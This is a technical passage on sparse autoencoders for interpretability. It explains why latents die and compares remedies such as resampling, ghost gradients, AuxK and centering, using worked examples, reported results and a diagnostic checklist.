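$$a = s\, u \cdot (x - b)$$

If $u$ is the direction of $x - b$, the activation equals $s \lVert x - b \rVert$. If $u$ is instead the direction of the residual error $e$, the activation is about $s \lVert e \rVert$, provided $e$ is perpendicular to what the live latents reconstruct. The error is usually much shorter than the input, so the same $s$ gives a much weaker activation.

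A rough calculation shows how narrow the margin can be. With $k = 32$ and inputs of length 1, 32 perpendicular latents that shared an input equally would each have an activation of $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. Real activations are unequal. For the text embedding model BGE-Base, Bangachev and colleagues found that the 95th percentile of the nonzero activations was about 16 times the 5th. If we assume that strong activations are about 0.33, weak ones are about 0.02, which we use as the threshold for entering the top $k$. For the table, we also assume that the residual error has length 0.3 and that unrelated inputs are spread evenly over the model's 768 dimensions, so their pre-activations have a standard deviation of $s / \sqrt{768}$.

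| New encoder vector | Pre-activation on its own input | Unrelated inputs on which it reaches the top 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Input direction, length 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Error direction, length 0.1 | 0.03 | almost none |
| Error direction, length 1 | 0.30 | 29% |

A weak latent can therefore enter the top $k$, but only narrowly if it points in the error direction with a length of 0.1. If the error were shorter than 0.2, or the threshold higher than 0.03, the latent would not make the top $k$. The full-length vector would instead displace working latents on more than a quarter of unrelated inputs until training corrected it.

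Instead of using a fixed length, one could find the $k$-th largest pre-activation on the chosen input and set $s$ so that the new latent's pre-activation is just above it. We know of no test of this, but it is easy to check whether any choice of $s$ works by running a few batches that include the chosen inputs through the SAE and counting how many of the new latents fire.

### When new latents die again

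Resampling replaces a latent's weights but leaves the activations and the shared bias $b$ unchanged. If a large constant offset killed the old latent, the new one is subject to the same offset. This is an inference from the SAE's equations. Simon and colleagues tested AuxK and ghost gradients on activations with such an offset, but not resampling.

If $b$ is still near zero, latents given new random weights would die at the same rate as the original ones, with 39% dead-by-ReLU at an offset ratio of 15.

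Using the input's direction causes a different failure. At that offset ratio, two typical inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.996, because both consist mostly of the offset. All the new latents would point almost the same way and fire on every input. In a ReLU SAE, 1,000 of them with encoder vectors 0.2 long would together add a vector about 200 times as long as the input to the reconstruction. The gradient would then push all their pre-activations down at once, and many could end up below zero again.

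The live latents have usually learned to reconstruct the offset, but a small mistake in that reconstruction can make a new latent that points along the error either dead or active on every input. Suppose activations have a constant 1,000 in the first dimension, and the SAE reconstructs 1,001 on the chosen input. The error is −1 in that dimension. If the error in the other dimensions has length 5, scaling the whole error to length 1 leaves −0.196 in the first entry. With $b$ at zero, the offset contributes about −196 to $u \cdot x$, while the other dimensions contribute about 5, so the new latent is dead even on the input it came from. If the SAE had reconstructed 999 instead, the offset would have contributed about +196, and the latent would have fired on every input.

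With $b$ at the centre of the activations, the offset no longer contributes and the latent fires on the input used to set its direction. Centering should therefore come before resampling. When setting that direction, $b$ should also be subtracted from the input before the input is scaled to length 1. Otherwise, the new encoder vector still points mostly along the offset, which the encoder no longer receives.

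Centering does not help a TopK SAE when a few strong directions dominate the variance. The live latents learn those directions first, so most of the remaining error is in the weak ones. A new latent that points in a weak direction may have pre-activations too small to be selected. Lengthening its encoder vector enough to reach the top $k$ would also amplify its response to any strong direction it still overlaps with. Whitening the activations or removing the dominant directions corrects the imbalance in variance that causes this problem.

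Logging how many of the latents replaced at one check are dead again at the next can reveal these cases during training. If most of them are, the new weights are failing for the same reason as the old ones or are too weak to enter the top $k$. Each new latent's highest pre-activation on its own input can distinguish these causes. A strongly negative value suggests that the offset is the cause, while a small positive value below the $k$-th largest means that the encoder vector is too short or points in a weak direction.

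## Ghost gradients and auxiliary losses

Resampling replaces a dead latent's weights in one step, which can make the loss jump. The alternative is to keep the weights and add a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient, so that they move gradually until they fire. Anthropic proposed one such term, ghost gradients, in January 2024, and Gao and colleagues published another, AuxK, later that year, which takes less compute. Both train the dead latents to reconstruct the residual error $e$.

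### The ghost-gradient procedure

Anthropic adds the following steps to ordinary training:

1. Run the SAE as usual and calculate the residual error $e$ and the reconstruction loss $\lVert e \rVert^2$.
2. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 2 million tokens. Run only these through the SAE again, with $\exp(a_i)$ in place of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i)$. Their combined output is $g = \sum_{i\,\text{dead}} \exp(a_i)\, v_i$.
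3. Multiply $g$ by a number $s$ that makes it half as long as $e$. Treat $s$ as a constant when calculating gradients.
4. Calculate the ghost loss, $\lVert e - s g \rVert^2$.
5. Multiply the ghost loss by a factor that makes it equal to the reconstruction loss, and treat this factor as a constant too.
6. Add the result to the total loss.

The scaling factor in step 5 has to be treated as a constant, which is easy to get wrong. If gradients flow through the ghost loss in the factor's denominator, it cancels the ghost loss that the factor multiplies, and the new term has no gradient for the dead latents.

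In the two-dimensional example from the start, the live latents leave an error of $(0, 0.5)$ on the input $(2, 1)$. Latent 3 has the encoder vector $(-0.6, -0.8)$, the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a pre-activation of −2. Its ghost activation is $\exp(-2) = 0.135$, and step 3 scales its output to $(0.15, 0.2)$, which is half the length of the error. The ghost loss is 0.1125, which step 5 multiplies by 2.22 to match the reconstruction loss of 0.25.

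The gradient on latent 3's pre-activation is −0.167, and the gradient on its encoder vector is $-0.167 \times (2, 1) = (-0.33, -0.17)$. Descent therefore moves the encoder vector towards the input. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001, the pre-activation rises by about 0.001 per step. That is about twice the rise from the shared bias $b$ in the same example, and this update doesn't push the live latents down.

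### What the exponential does

The derivative of the ghost loss with respect to a dead latent's pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i} \lVert e - s g \rVert^2 = -2\, s \exp(a_i)\, (e - s g) \cdot v_i$$

The factor $\exp(a_i)$ is the derivative of the exponential activation and is always positive, so an inactive latent gets a gradient whenever its decoder vector $v_i$ has a nonzero component along the error that the ghost output does not yet reconstruct. Gradient descent raises the pre-activation if that component is positive. With a ReLU, the factor would be the step function $H(a_i)$, which is zero for every negative pre-activation.

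Adding up these derivatives for all the dead latents shows why step 3 shortens the output. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the ghost output and the error, the sum is

$$-\lVert e \rVert^2 \left( \cos\varphi - \tfrac{1}{2} \right)$$

When the angle $\varphi$ is less than 60 degrees, this sum is negative and the dead latents' pre-activations rise on the whole. When the angle is more than 60 degrees, the pre-activations fall at first and rise only after the decoder vectors have turned towards the error. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of the upward push as a tendency. If the ghost output were as long as the error, the sum would be $2 \lVert e \rVert^2 (1 - \cos\varphi)$, which is never negative, so the pre-activations would never rise on the whole.

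The exponential also makes the gradient weak for latents far below zero. The exponential is 0.135 at a pre-activation of −2 but 0.000045 at −10. The scaling in step 3 compensates if all the dead latents are equally far below zero, because a smaller $g$ gives a larger $s$, but it can't correct for differences between them. If one dead latent is at −2 and another at −10, the second gets a gradient about 3,000 times weaker.

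Adam can partly make up for this, since it turns even a small steady gradient into steps about as large as the learning rate. That stops working once the gradient is smaller than the constant in Adam's denominator, for which Gao and colleagues often used $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$. If one latent's pre-activation is −30 and another's is −2, the first would have a gradient of roughly $7 \times 10^{-13}$, and its steps would be about a thousandth of their usual size.

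A large constant offset produces pre-activations far below −30. In AlphaFold3, the mean activation vector has a norm of about 80,000 in 384 dimensions, so the pre-activations of an untrained SAE are typically about 4,000 above or below zero. In single-precision arithmetic, the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero, so most latents with negative pre-activations would get no ghost gradient.

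Simon and colleagues tested ghost gradients on ReLU SAEs with 8,192 latents and four strengths of the L1 penalty. Ghost gradients prevented some of the deaths caused by the penalty, but not those caused by an offset. They suspect that very negative pre-activations make the gradient too small, but did not confirm this. The calculation above supports this explanation for extreme offsets. For milder offsets, Adam and the scaling in step 3 should preserve more of the signal than the explanation implies.

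### How Anthropic's view changed

In January 2024, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents and often none. With the same number of live latents, the SAEs were as good as or better than those trained with resampling. The main drawback was the second pass, which roughly doubled the compute.

A month later, Anthropic reported that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training, so ghost gradients had acted on the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, even though that loss did not include the ghost term. This may be because the ghost term, which has no sparsity penalty, helped ordinary latents find useful decoder directions before the L1 penalty could make them inactive, much as gradually increasing the penalty does. Anthropic did not test this explanation and said it did not understand well when or why ghost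 gradients helped.

The same update reported that ghost gradients had been a big improvement for one-layer language models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. By March, Anthropic had fixed other bugs and changed its training procedure, and it no longer saw a meaningful benefit from several methods it had recommended earlier. Anthropic added a note to the January post saying that its view of ghost gradients had changed and referring readers to the March update.

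The method had therefore at least partly compensated for problems elsewhere in Anthropic's training. Its results still show that a gradient can revive dead latents, but they are weak evidence that ghost gradients would improve an SAE with well-chosen settings, particularly at twice the compute.

### AuxK

AuxK keeps the idea of reconstructing the error but uses only a few dead latents on each input. Gao and colleagues flag a latent as dead when it has not fired for 10 million tokens. On each input, they take the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations, a set we can call $D$, and add a second reconstruction loss:

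$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i v_i, \qquad L_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{total}} = L + \alpha L_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" usually sets the weight $\alpha$ to 1/32 and $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ to a power of two close to half the length of the activation vector, such as 512 for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Training was not very sensitive to either value.

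AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute, because the SAE has already calculated every pre-activation and only the decoding is extra. With 1.8 million dead latents and 768-dimensional activations, ghost gradients decode all the dead latents, which takes about 1.4 billion multiplications per token. AuxK decodes 512 of them, which takes about 400,000.

The auxiliary loss selects 512 of the 1.8 million dead latents separately for each input, so a training step can include many more than 512 of them. A batch of 131,072 tokens gives 67 million selections per step, or about 37 per dead latent if they are spread evenly. A batch of 4,096 tokens gives only about one per dead latent. The selections will be less evenly spread if a large offset puts the same dead latents at the top on every input.

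The batch size also determines how many steps pass before AuxK starts to work, because AuxK applies only to latents that have not fired for the whole window. A window of ten million tokens lasts 76 steps with Gao and colleagues' batches but about 2,400 with batches of 4,096 tokens. On a short run with small batches, a shorter window gives AuxK more time to work. As with ghost gradients, wrongly flagging a latent as dead does little damage.

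The length of the error changes during training, so Gao and colleagues normalize the auxiliary loss separately for each token, whereas they fix the normalization of the main loss at the start. In large runs, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN, and they set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

### One AuxK step on a dead latent

We now use the same three latents without the L1 penalty and with $k = 1$. On the input $(1, 1.5)$, the pre-activations are 1, 0.75 and −1.8, so only latent 1 fires. It reconstructs the input as $(1, 0)$, leaving an error of $(0, 1.5)$. We assume that latents 2 and 3 have been inactive long enough to count as dead and that $k_{\mathrm{aux}} = 1$.

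AuxK selects latent 2, which has the higher pre-activation. Its decoder vector is $(0, 1)$, so it reconstructs the error as $(0, 0.75)$, and the auxiliary loss is $0.75^2 = 0.5625$. The gradients, without the normalization for each token, are:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{aux}}}{\partial z_2} = -2\,(e - \hat{e}) \cdot v_2 = -1.5, \qquad \alpha \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{aux}}}{\partial w_2} = \frac{-1.5}{32} \times (1, 1.5) = (-0.047, -0.070)$$

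One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes latent 2's encoder vector from $(0, 0.5)$ to $(0.005, 0.507)$ and raises its pre-activation from 0.75 to 0.765. If latent 1 did not change, latent 2's pre-activation would exceed latent 1's after 20 such steps. Latent 2 would then fire at about 1, which would lower the squared error from 2.25 to 1.25, and the main loss would train it from then on.

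AuxK raises a latent's activation only as far as the amount of error along its decoder vector, which is 1.5 here. On the earlier input $(2, 1)$, that amount is 1, while latent 1 has a pre-activation of 2, so AuxK alone would never get latent 2 selected there. This is reasonable, since using latent 2 instead of latent 1 would make the reconstruction worse.

In trained SAEs, a latent can usually enter the top $k$ with a pre-activation much smaller than the largest one. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that the $k$-th largest pre-activation was typically 6% to 15% of the largest one on the same token, in public TopK SAEs for two small Pythia models. A dead latent that explains a modest part of the error can therefore often enter the top $k$.

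### ReLU or raw pre-activations

The AuxK formula doesn't specify $z_i$ when a selected dead latent has a negative pre-activation. Gao and colleagues define TopK without a ReLU but apply one in their code. They saw no difference in training, because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive. That reasoning does not apply to dead latents, many of which can have negative pre-activations on every input.

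Simon and colleagues' AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents. If $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ were 2 in the example, AuxK would also select latent 3, but the ReLU would turn that latent's pre-activation of −1.8 into zero and make its gradient zero. With a ReLU, AuxK can help only latents that are dead-by-TopK.

With raw pre-activations, latent 3 would contribute $-1.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-1.08, -1.44)$ to the reconstruction of the error. This makes the reconstruction much worse, and the derivative of $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ with respect to the pre-activation is −4.8. Gradient descent therefore raises the pre-activation strongly, so this version can reach dead-by-ReLU latents.

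Raw pre-activations have two drawbacks, which follow from the formula. First, a latent can reduce the auxiliary loss by combining a negative activation with a decoder vector that points away from the error. The SAE cannot use that combination, so the latent stays dead even as the auxiliary loss falls. Second, AuxK selects the highest-scoring dead latents, so it reaches negative ones only on inputs where fewer than $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ dead latents are positive. In the earlier example with an offset ratio of 15, about 4,880 latents were dead-by-TopK. AuxK selects only 512 latents, so it would have to revive most of these before it selected a dead-by-ReLU latent.

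| Method | Dead-by-TopK latents | Dead-by-ReLU latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost gradients | can reach | can reach, unless far below zero |
| AuxK with a ReLU | can reach | cannot reach |
| AuxK with raw pre-activations | can reach | can reach when places are left over |

Anthropic's pre-activation loss of January 2025 can also send gradient to dead-by-ReLU latents if it acts on pre-activations. But it raises the pre-activation of every silent latent by the same rule, whether or not activating that latent would reduce the error.

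Some SAEs cannot have dead-by-ReLU latents because they allow negative activations. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the latents into groups. On each token, their SAE keeps the groups whose pre-activation vectors are longest and passes on their values unchanged, including negative ones. Their GPT-2 SAE has 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active per token. A group can still go unselected on every input. Dalili and Mahdavi add an auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents on the residual error, and they describe it as a heuristic for stabilizing training.

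### Tied initialization

AuxK revives latents after they die. Gao and colleagues combine it with tied initialization, which makes latents less likely to die early in training. They initialize each decoder vector in a random direction and its encoder vector parallel to it, then train the two as separate parameters.

The benefit comes from the first gradients. For example, a latent with the encoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a pre-activation of 2 on the input $(2, 1)$ when all biases are zero, so it fires. Assuming no other latent is active, the table compares a tied decoder vector with one that happens to point in an unhelpful direction.

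| Decoder vector | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error if silent | Gradient on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), tied | (1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0.6), untied | (−1.6, 1.2) | 13 | 5 | 6 |

The tied latent already fires at the best strength for its direction. The untied one makes the reconstruction worse than if it had not fired, so the gradient pushes its activation down. When the encoder and decoder vectors are drawn independently, this happens on about half of the inputs on which a latent first fires, and the gradient may push many latents below zero before their decoder vectors have changed direction enough. With tied vectors, a latent that fires on an input always adds a direction that the input contains, though it can add too much of it when other latents add the same direction.

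Tied initialization cannot prevent latents from being dead before training starts. The encoder vectors are random with or without tying, so an offset or a few dominant directions in the input leave the same share of latents dead.

Gao and colleagues found that tied initialization substantially lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2 small with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$. They also tried scaling the encoder vectors so that the initial reconstructions were as long as the inputs. This had no effect with tied vectors and was slightly harmful without them, so what matters is the direction of the encoder vectors rather than their exact length.

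### The ablation and the 16-million-latent SAE

In their main test of the two remedies, Gao and colleagues used SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, again with $k = 32$. Without any remedy, up to 90% of latents died. With AuxK, tied initialization or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the improvement to using both together.

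An early spike in dead latents is therefore no reason to stop a run that uses AuxK, but a share that is still rising late in training is more worrying. Gao and colleagues also observed informally that lowering the learning rate towards the end of some runs reduced the number of dead latents.

The ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, trained with four rounds of resampling, ended with no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs. This was not a direct comparison of resampling with AuxK, because the activation functions and losses also differed, but it shows that AuxK is not the only way to keep the share of dead latents low on that model.

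Gao and colleagues used both remedies to train their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4's layers. About 1.1 million latents (7%) were dead. That left about 15 million alive, more than in the 34-million-latent Claude SAE. They did not have enough compute to train until the error levelled off, and with more training the dead share might have fallen further, as it usually did in the GPT-2 runs.

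Even with 93% of its latents alive, this SAE lost much of the information in GPT-4's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

### AuxK on activations with a constant offset

In Simon and colleagues' synthetic runs with an offset ratio of $\gamma = 20$, runs with AuxK had clearly fewer dead-by-ReLU latents, but dead-by-TopK latents revived at about the same speed with and without it. This is unexpected because AuxK with a ReLU gives no gradient to dead-by-ReLU latents, so one would expect it to help mainly with dead-by-TopK ones.

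When the threshold for entering the top $k$ drops suddenly, some latents enter the top $k$ while the pre-activations of others fall below zero. AuxK trains the dead-by-TopK latents during this drop, which helps keep their pre-activations above zero. It therefore prevents new dead-by-ReLU latents but does not revive existing ones.

Simon and colleagues found that with AuxK, there was almost no net rise in dead-by-ReLU latents during the drop for $\gamma$ up to 20. Without AuxK, new deaths cancelled half of the revivals at $\gamma = 20$. From about $\gamma = 25$, the drop was too steep for AuxK to prevent these deaths, and at $\gamma = 30$ they cancelled nearly all of the revivals with or without AuxK.

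They add that at high $\gamma$, most dead-by-ReLU latents were dead from the start, so preventing new deaths helps less. This can only be part of the reason, because the formula for untrained SAEs gives only slightly different dead-by-ReLU rates, 38% at $\gamma = 14$ and 44% at $\gamma = 30$. The later recovery of those latents differs much more, and it depends on how fast the shared bias $b$ learns the offset. AuxK did not make $b$ learn noticeably faster at any of the five offsets tested, from 8 to 50.

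The results at $\gamma = 40$ are inconsistent. In one synthetic test, AuxK reduced dead latents to nearly zero, but only after about 800,000 steps. In another, with 8,192 latents, more than 84% were dead with AuxK at every learning rate except the highest. Simon and colleagues do not explain the difference. The first test probably used their default of 100 latents, and the training lengths may have differed too. These results suggest that AuxK is slow and unreliable at such offsets, but not that it always fails.

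On real activations from layer 24 of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, where it levelled off, while centering the activations kept it near zero. On the networks with the most dead latents, AuxK could not bring the share below 75%. It is therefore worth centering the activations first and adding AuxK for the latents that die afterwards.

### Live latents that respond to length

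AuxK can also bring the share of dead latents close to zero without fixing the underlying cause. The clearest case is in *Size Doesn't Matter*, which compares standard SAEs with SAEs that score latents mainly by direction.

A standard pre-activation is a dot product, so it doubles when the input doubles in length. With BatchTopK, tokens with long activation vectors can therefore take most of the places in a batch. The language model itself pays little attention to this length, because it normalizes the vector before each layer reads it. The cosine-scored SAE therefore replaces the dot product with

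$$a_i = B\, \lVert x - b \rVert^{\,p} \cos(x - b,\, w_i) + c_i$$

where the scale $B$ and the exponent $p$ are learned. With $p = 0$, only direction counts. With $p = 1$, the score is a dot product again. Training settled on $p \approx 0.26$ when all latents shared one exponent, and on an average of 0.08 when each latent had its own.

Without AuxK, cosine scoring reduced the dead share by itself. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with 16,384 latents and 50 million tokens, with a separate exponent for each latent:

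| Layer | Dead, standard | Dead, cosine-scored |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

The difference was larger on Gemma-2-2B, where 54% to 69% of latents died in the standard SAEs and at most 0.1% died in the cosine-scored ones.

With AuxK, almost no latents were dead in either the standard or the cosine-scored SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. These runs used 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens, so they do not isolate the effect of AuxK, but they do allow a comparison of two SAEs with the same share of dead latents. Both explained about 77% of the variance. Across eight sets of labelled texts, the single latent that best predicted each set's labels was 66.7% accurate on average in the standard SAE and 81.3% in the cosine-scored one.

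To explain this gap, they matched latents that fired on the same tokens and had similar decoder vectors. When they used only the matched latents, the gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0 in the run they examined. The standard SAE had 55,789 live latents without a match. These made up most of its dictionary and responded largely to vector length, with 86% of their activations falling on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

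Some of these latents may still be useful. A language model rated about 20% of latents interpretable in both designs, and the standard SAE detected sentiment better. Length may carry information that the eight tests mostly do not measure.

AuxK did not prevent collapse in a variant that let each latent's exponent change independently. On layer 27, 83.4% of latents died, about 43,000 of them within 500 steps. The exponents of some latents had grown, which increased their scores on long vectors, so all the others needed higher scores to activate. Learning one shared exponent plus a small adjustment for each latent reduced the dead share to 0.4%.

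## Judging the result and choosing a remedy

An SAE can have almost no dead latents and still be poor. Simon and colleagues' three comparisons of SAEs with and without mean-centering provide the most relevant evidence on how much an SAE improves when its dead latents come alive.

### Three tests of quality

The first test counts biological concepts. From 833 annotations in the protein database Swiss-Prot, Simon and colleagues kept the 187 that latents for another protein model, ESM2, had detected at least moderately well. Using 10,000 random proteins, they trained a probe on each latent of SAEs for layer 24 of ESM3. They counted a concept as found if at least one latent reached an F1 above 0.7. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. In this test, as noted earlier, a centered SAE with 2,048 latents found 100 concepts,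 while an uncentered one with 8,192 found 73.

The number of live latents may not fully explain this gap. In runs with $k = 64$, about 75% of latents on this layer were dead without centering. At that rate, the larger SAE would have about 2,050 live latents, as many as the smaller one has in total. More may have died in the concept test, which used $k = 16$. But centering probably also improved the latents that would have been alive without it.

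Reducing the dead share does not guarantee a better SAE. In another result from the same layer, rescaling each token to a fixed length left far fewer latents dead, but the SAE found fewer concepts than the uncentered baseline.

The second test uses synthetic activations built from known directions, with an offset ratio of 40. For each true direction, Simon and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity with any decoder vector, then averaged the results. The centered SAE scored 0.97 and the uncentered one 0.38. With their default of 100 latents in 50 dimensions, random decoder vectors would score about 0.35, so the uncentered SAE had learned almost none of the true directions.

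The third test uses a separate network to measure whether the inputs that most strongly activate a latent resemble each other. On ESM3, the uncentered SAE had about 1,400 live latents out of 8,192, and scores fell to zero at around the 1,500th latent. With centering, about 5,000 latents scored above zero, and about twice as many as before scored above 0.5. Centering therefore produced more high-scoring latents, but they made up a smaller share of the latents with nonzero scores. On the image model DINOv3, the uncentered SAE had almost no latents with meaningful scores, while the centered one had them across most of the dictionary.

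All three tests compare centering with no centering, so they cannot separate the benefit of extra live latents from centering's other effects. An uncentered SAE, for instance, has to use some of its live latents to represent the offset.

### Are revived latents useful?

No study appears to have followed individual latents through death and revival and then tested their quality. The closest evidence comes from *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which trains a related network with a TopK step. Its hidden units also die, and an auxiliary loss revives many of them. Many dead units scored poorly on automated interpretability, which measures how well a written description predicts a unit's activity. Units that fired more often generally scored better. The results do not show whether a given unit's score improved after revival.

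*Aligned Training* constrains the weights during training so that few latents die. This brought the share of dead latents close to zero on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and the models also predicted text better from the SAE's reconstructions. That improvement is only indirect evidence that having more live latents helps, because it could come from the constraint itself.

A direct test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could log which latents AuxK ever flagged as dead during training, then compare those alive at the end with never-flagged latents of similar firing frequency. They would compare blind interpretability ratings and the increase in error when each latent is switched off.

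### When a low dead share misleads

A latent can fire often enough to count as alive and still contribute almost nothing, as in the ultralow-frequency cluster. But a latent that rarely fires is not necessarily useless. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between firing frequency and interpretability. One of its clearest latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples (0.03%), though that is still about 3,000 times as often as a latent with a frequency of $10^{-7}$.

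At the other extreme, a latent that fires on every input is alive, but the fact that it fires does not distinguish one input from another. Under TopK, it also always takes up one of the $k$ places. Large offsets produce many such latents. Some of them carry information, such as a token's position in the text, in how strongly they activate, so they are worth inspecting before removal.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot because their firing frequencies can look normal. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that the standard loss does not directly penalize similar decoder vectors. If a latent with activation $z$ splits into two copies with activation $z/2$ each, the reconstruction and the L1 penalty stay the same. With TopK, the copies take up two of the $k$ places instead of one, which somewhat discourages duplication.

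Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, therefore measure the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated:

$$\text{usable share} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{dead}} + n_{\text{duplicated}}}{n}$$

One way to count duplicated latents is to group latents so that every pair in a group has a decoder cosine similarity above a threshold, then count every latent in a group of two or more. The final count is the average over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In one run on the image model CLIP, none of the 12,288 latents were dead, but 9,270 were duplicated, leaving 25% usable. This run used a sparse-coding method without a trained encoder rather than a standard SAE, but the measurement works for both. Among the standard designs, ReLU SAEs were particularly prone to duplicates, while TopK designs had many dead latents in some settings.

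The lower thresholds may count related but distinct latents as duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found only a moderate rank correlation (0.42) between the similarity of two decoder vectors and the similarity of the latents' written descriptions. Reading a few pairs before merging or deleting any latents is therefore worthwhile.

Even a dictionary with no dead or duplicated latents may not be reproducible. On CLIP, Matryoshka SAEs trained with AuxK had a usable share of about 100%. But when Choi and colleagues matched the latents of two runs that differed only in random seed, the matched decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. Retraining the SAE would therefore give a substantially different set of latents.

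An SAE can avoid dead latents by giving up sparsity. The centered JumpReLU SAEs of Simon and colleagues did this on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, with more than 640 latents active per input. Shares of dead latents are therefore comparable only between SAEs with similar L0. Even then, two SAEs can differ in quality: *Size Doesn't Matter* found a gap in probing performance between standard and cosine-scored SAEs.

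### What average interpretability scores leave out

Automated interpretability needs examples of a latent firing, so the average score usually excludes dead latents. It can also exclude latents that fire rarely. The SAEBench procedure used in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards any latent with no firings beyond its few strongest, because it also needs weaker examples.

Averaging interpretability over only the live latents can make an SAE with fewer interpretable latents look better. Suppose 6,000 of an SAE's 10,000 latents are dead and 80% of the 4,000 live ones are interpretable, which gives 3,200 interpretable latents. If AuxK then revives 5,000 latents and 40% of them are interpretable, the SAE has 5,200 interpretable latents, but its average falls from 80% to 58%.

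Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that averaging interpretability scores over uniformly sampled latents does not penalize an SAE whose most active latents are hard to interpret. They explore weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. Suppose an SAE has 8,192 latents and an L0 of 64, and 32 uninterpretable latents fire on every token. If 80% of the others are interpretable regardless of frequency, the unweighted average is about 80%. The weighted average is 40%, because the 32 uninterpretable latents account for half of all firings.

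The weighted average has the opposite weakness, since it gives rare latents almost no influence. A useful report includes both averages, the number of interpretable latents, and the number of latents left out because they were dead or too rare.

### When to leave latents dead

Deleting a dead latent after training leaves the reconstruction unchanged on every input where the latent does not fire. It also saves the compute used for the latent's pre-activation. The risk is deleting a latent that fires on inputs missing from the sample. Counting activations over 100 million tokens reduces that risk, as does including the kind of data the SAE will run on.

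Removing live latents makes the reconstruction worse. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prunes latents that are hard to interpret or that have little useful effect on the model's output when they are turned up. It then freezes the pruned SAE and trains additional units to restore reconstruction quality and represent concepts that the user chooses.

Whether revival is worth the compute depends on how many latents it revives. AuxK adds about 10% to training compute, which could instead train a dictionary about 10% larger. Even if AuxK revived every dead latent, it would give more live latents than the larger dictionary only if the dead share without AuxK was above about 9%, assuming that share is the same at both sizes. For ghost gradients, the break-even share is the 50% calculated earlier.

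Leaving latents dead is therefore reasonable when only a few percent are dead, when most of those that died were already in the ultralow cluster, or when the live latents are sufficient for the intended use. If a large share is dead before training, centering is worth trying because it takes almost no extra work and may prevent most of these deaths.

### A diagnostic checklist

The table starts with causes present before training, because revival methods work poorly while those causes remain. Each measurement should use the same data and window for counting dead latents.

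| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming measurement | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many dead at the first step, including some dead-by-ReLU | Constant offset | High $\gamma$; dead share falls after centering | Start $b$ at the geometric median |
| Many still dead-by-TopK after centering | Variance in few directions | Effective rank below about 2% of dimensions | Whitening, or removing a single dominant direction |
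| Few dead at first, then a sudden rise | Learning rate or sparsity penalty too high | Short runs that change one setting at a time | Lower that setting, or raise the penalty more slowly |
| Slow rise late in a long run | Useless latents dying, or Adam's oversized steps on rare latents | Firing frequencies before death | Leave ultralow latents dead; otherwise try SparseAdam |
| Rise only in larger dictionaries | Too few updates per latent | Live count and tokens per latent at two sizes | More tokens and a lower learning rate, or fewer latents |
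| Dead-by-TopK latents remain | Too weak to enter the top $k$ | Highest pre-activation above zero | AuxK with tied initialization |
| Dead-by-ReLU latents remain | Training pushed them below zero | Highest pre-activation at or below zero | Resampling, or leaky AuxK |
| Few dead, but poor results | Duplicates, always-active latents or high L0 | Decoder similarities, frequency histogram and L0 | Fix sparsity first, then retrain with fewer latents |

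Simon and colleagues recommend centering alone if it leaves fewer than 5% of latents dead before training, and whitening otherwise. For attention outputs, Active Subspace Initialization is a less invasive alternative.

Ordinary AuxK with a ReLU gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. In Leaky AuxK, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces that ReLU with a leaky one, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. In a synthetic check, latents that had received no gradient now received one, without the large responses that raw pre-activations produced. The check did not test whether the latents later became useful.

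### Case 1: a TopK SAE with 75% dead at the first step

Suppose the SAE has 8,192 latents, $k = 64$ and $b$ at zero. Training has not changed any weights yet, so the learning rate and optimiser cannot have caused the dead latents. The likely causes are an offset and concentrated variance, which would produce different measurements.

| Measurement | If an offset is the cause | If concentrated variance is the cause |
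|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | about 2.4 | could be near zero |
| Dead-by-ReLU | about 4% | about 0% |
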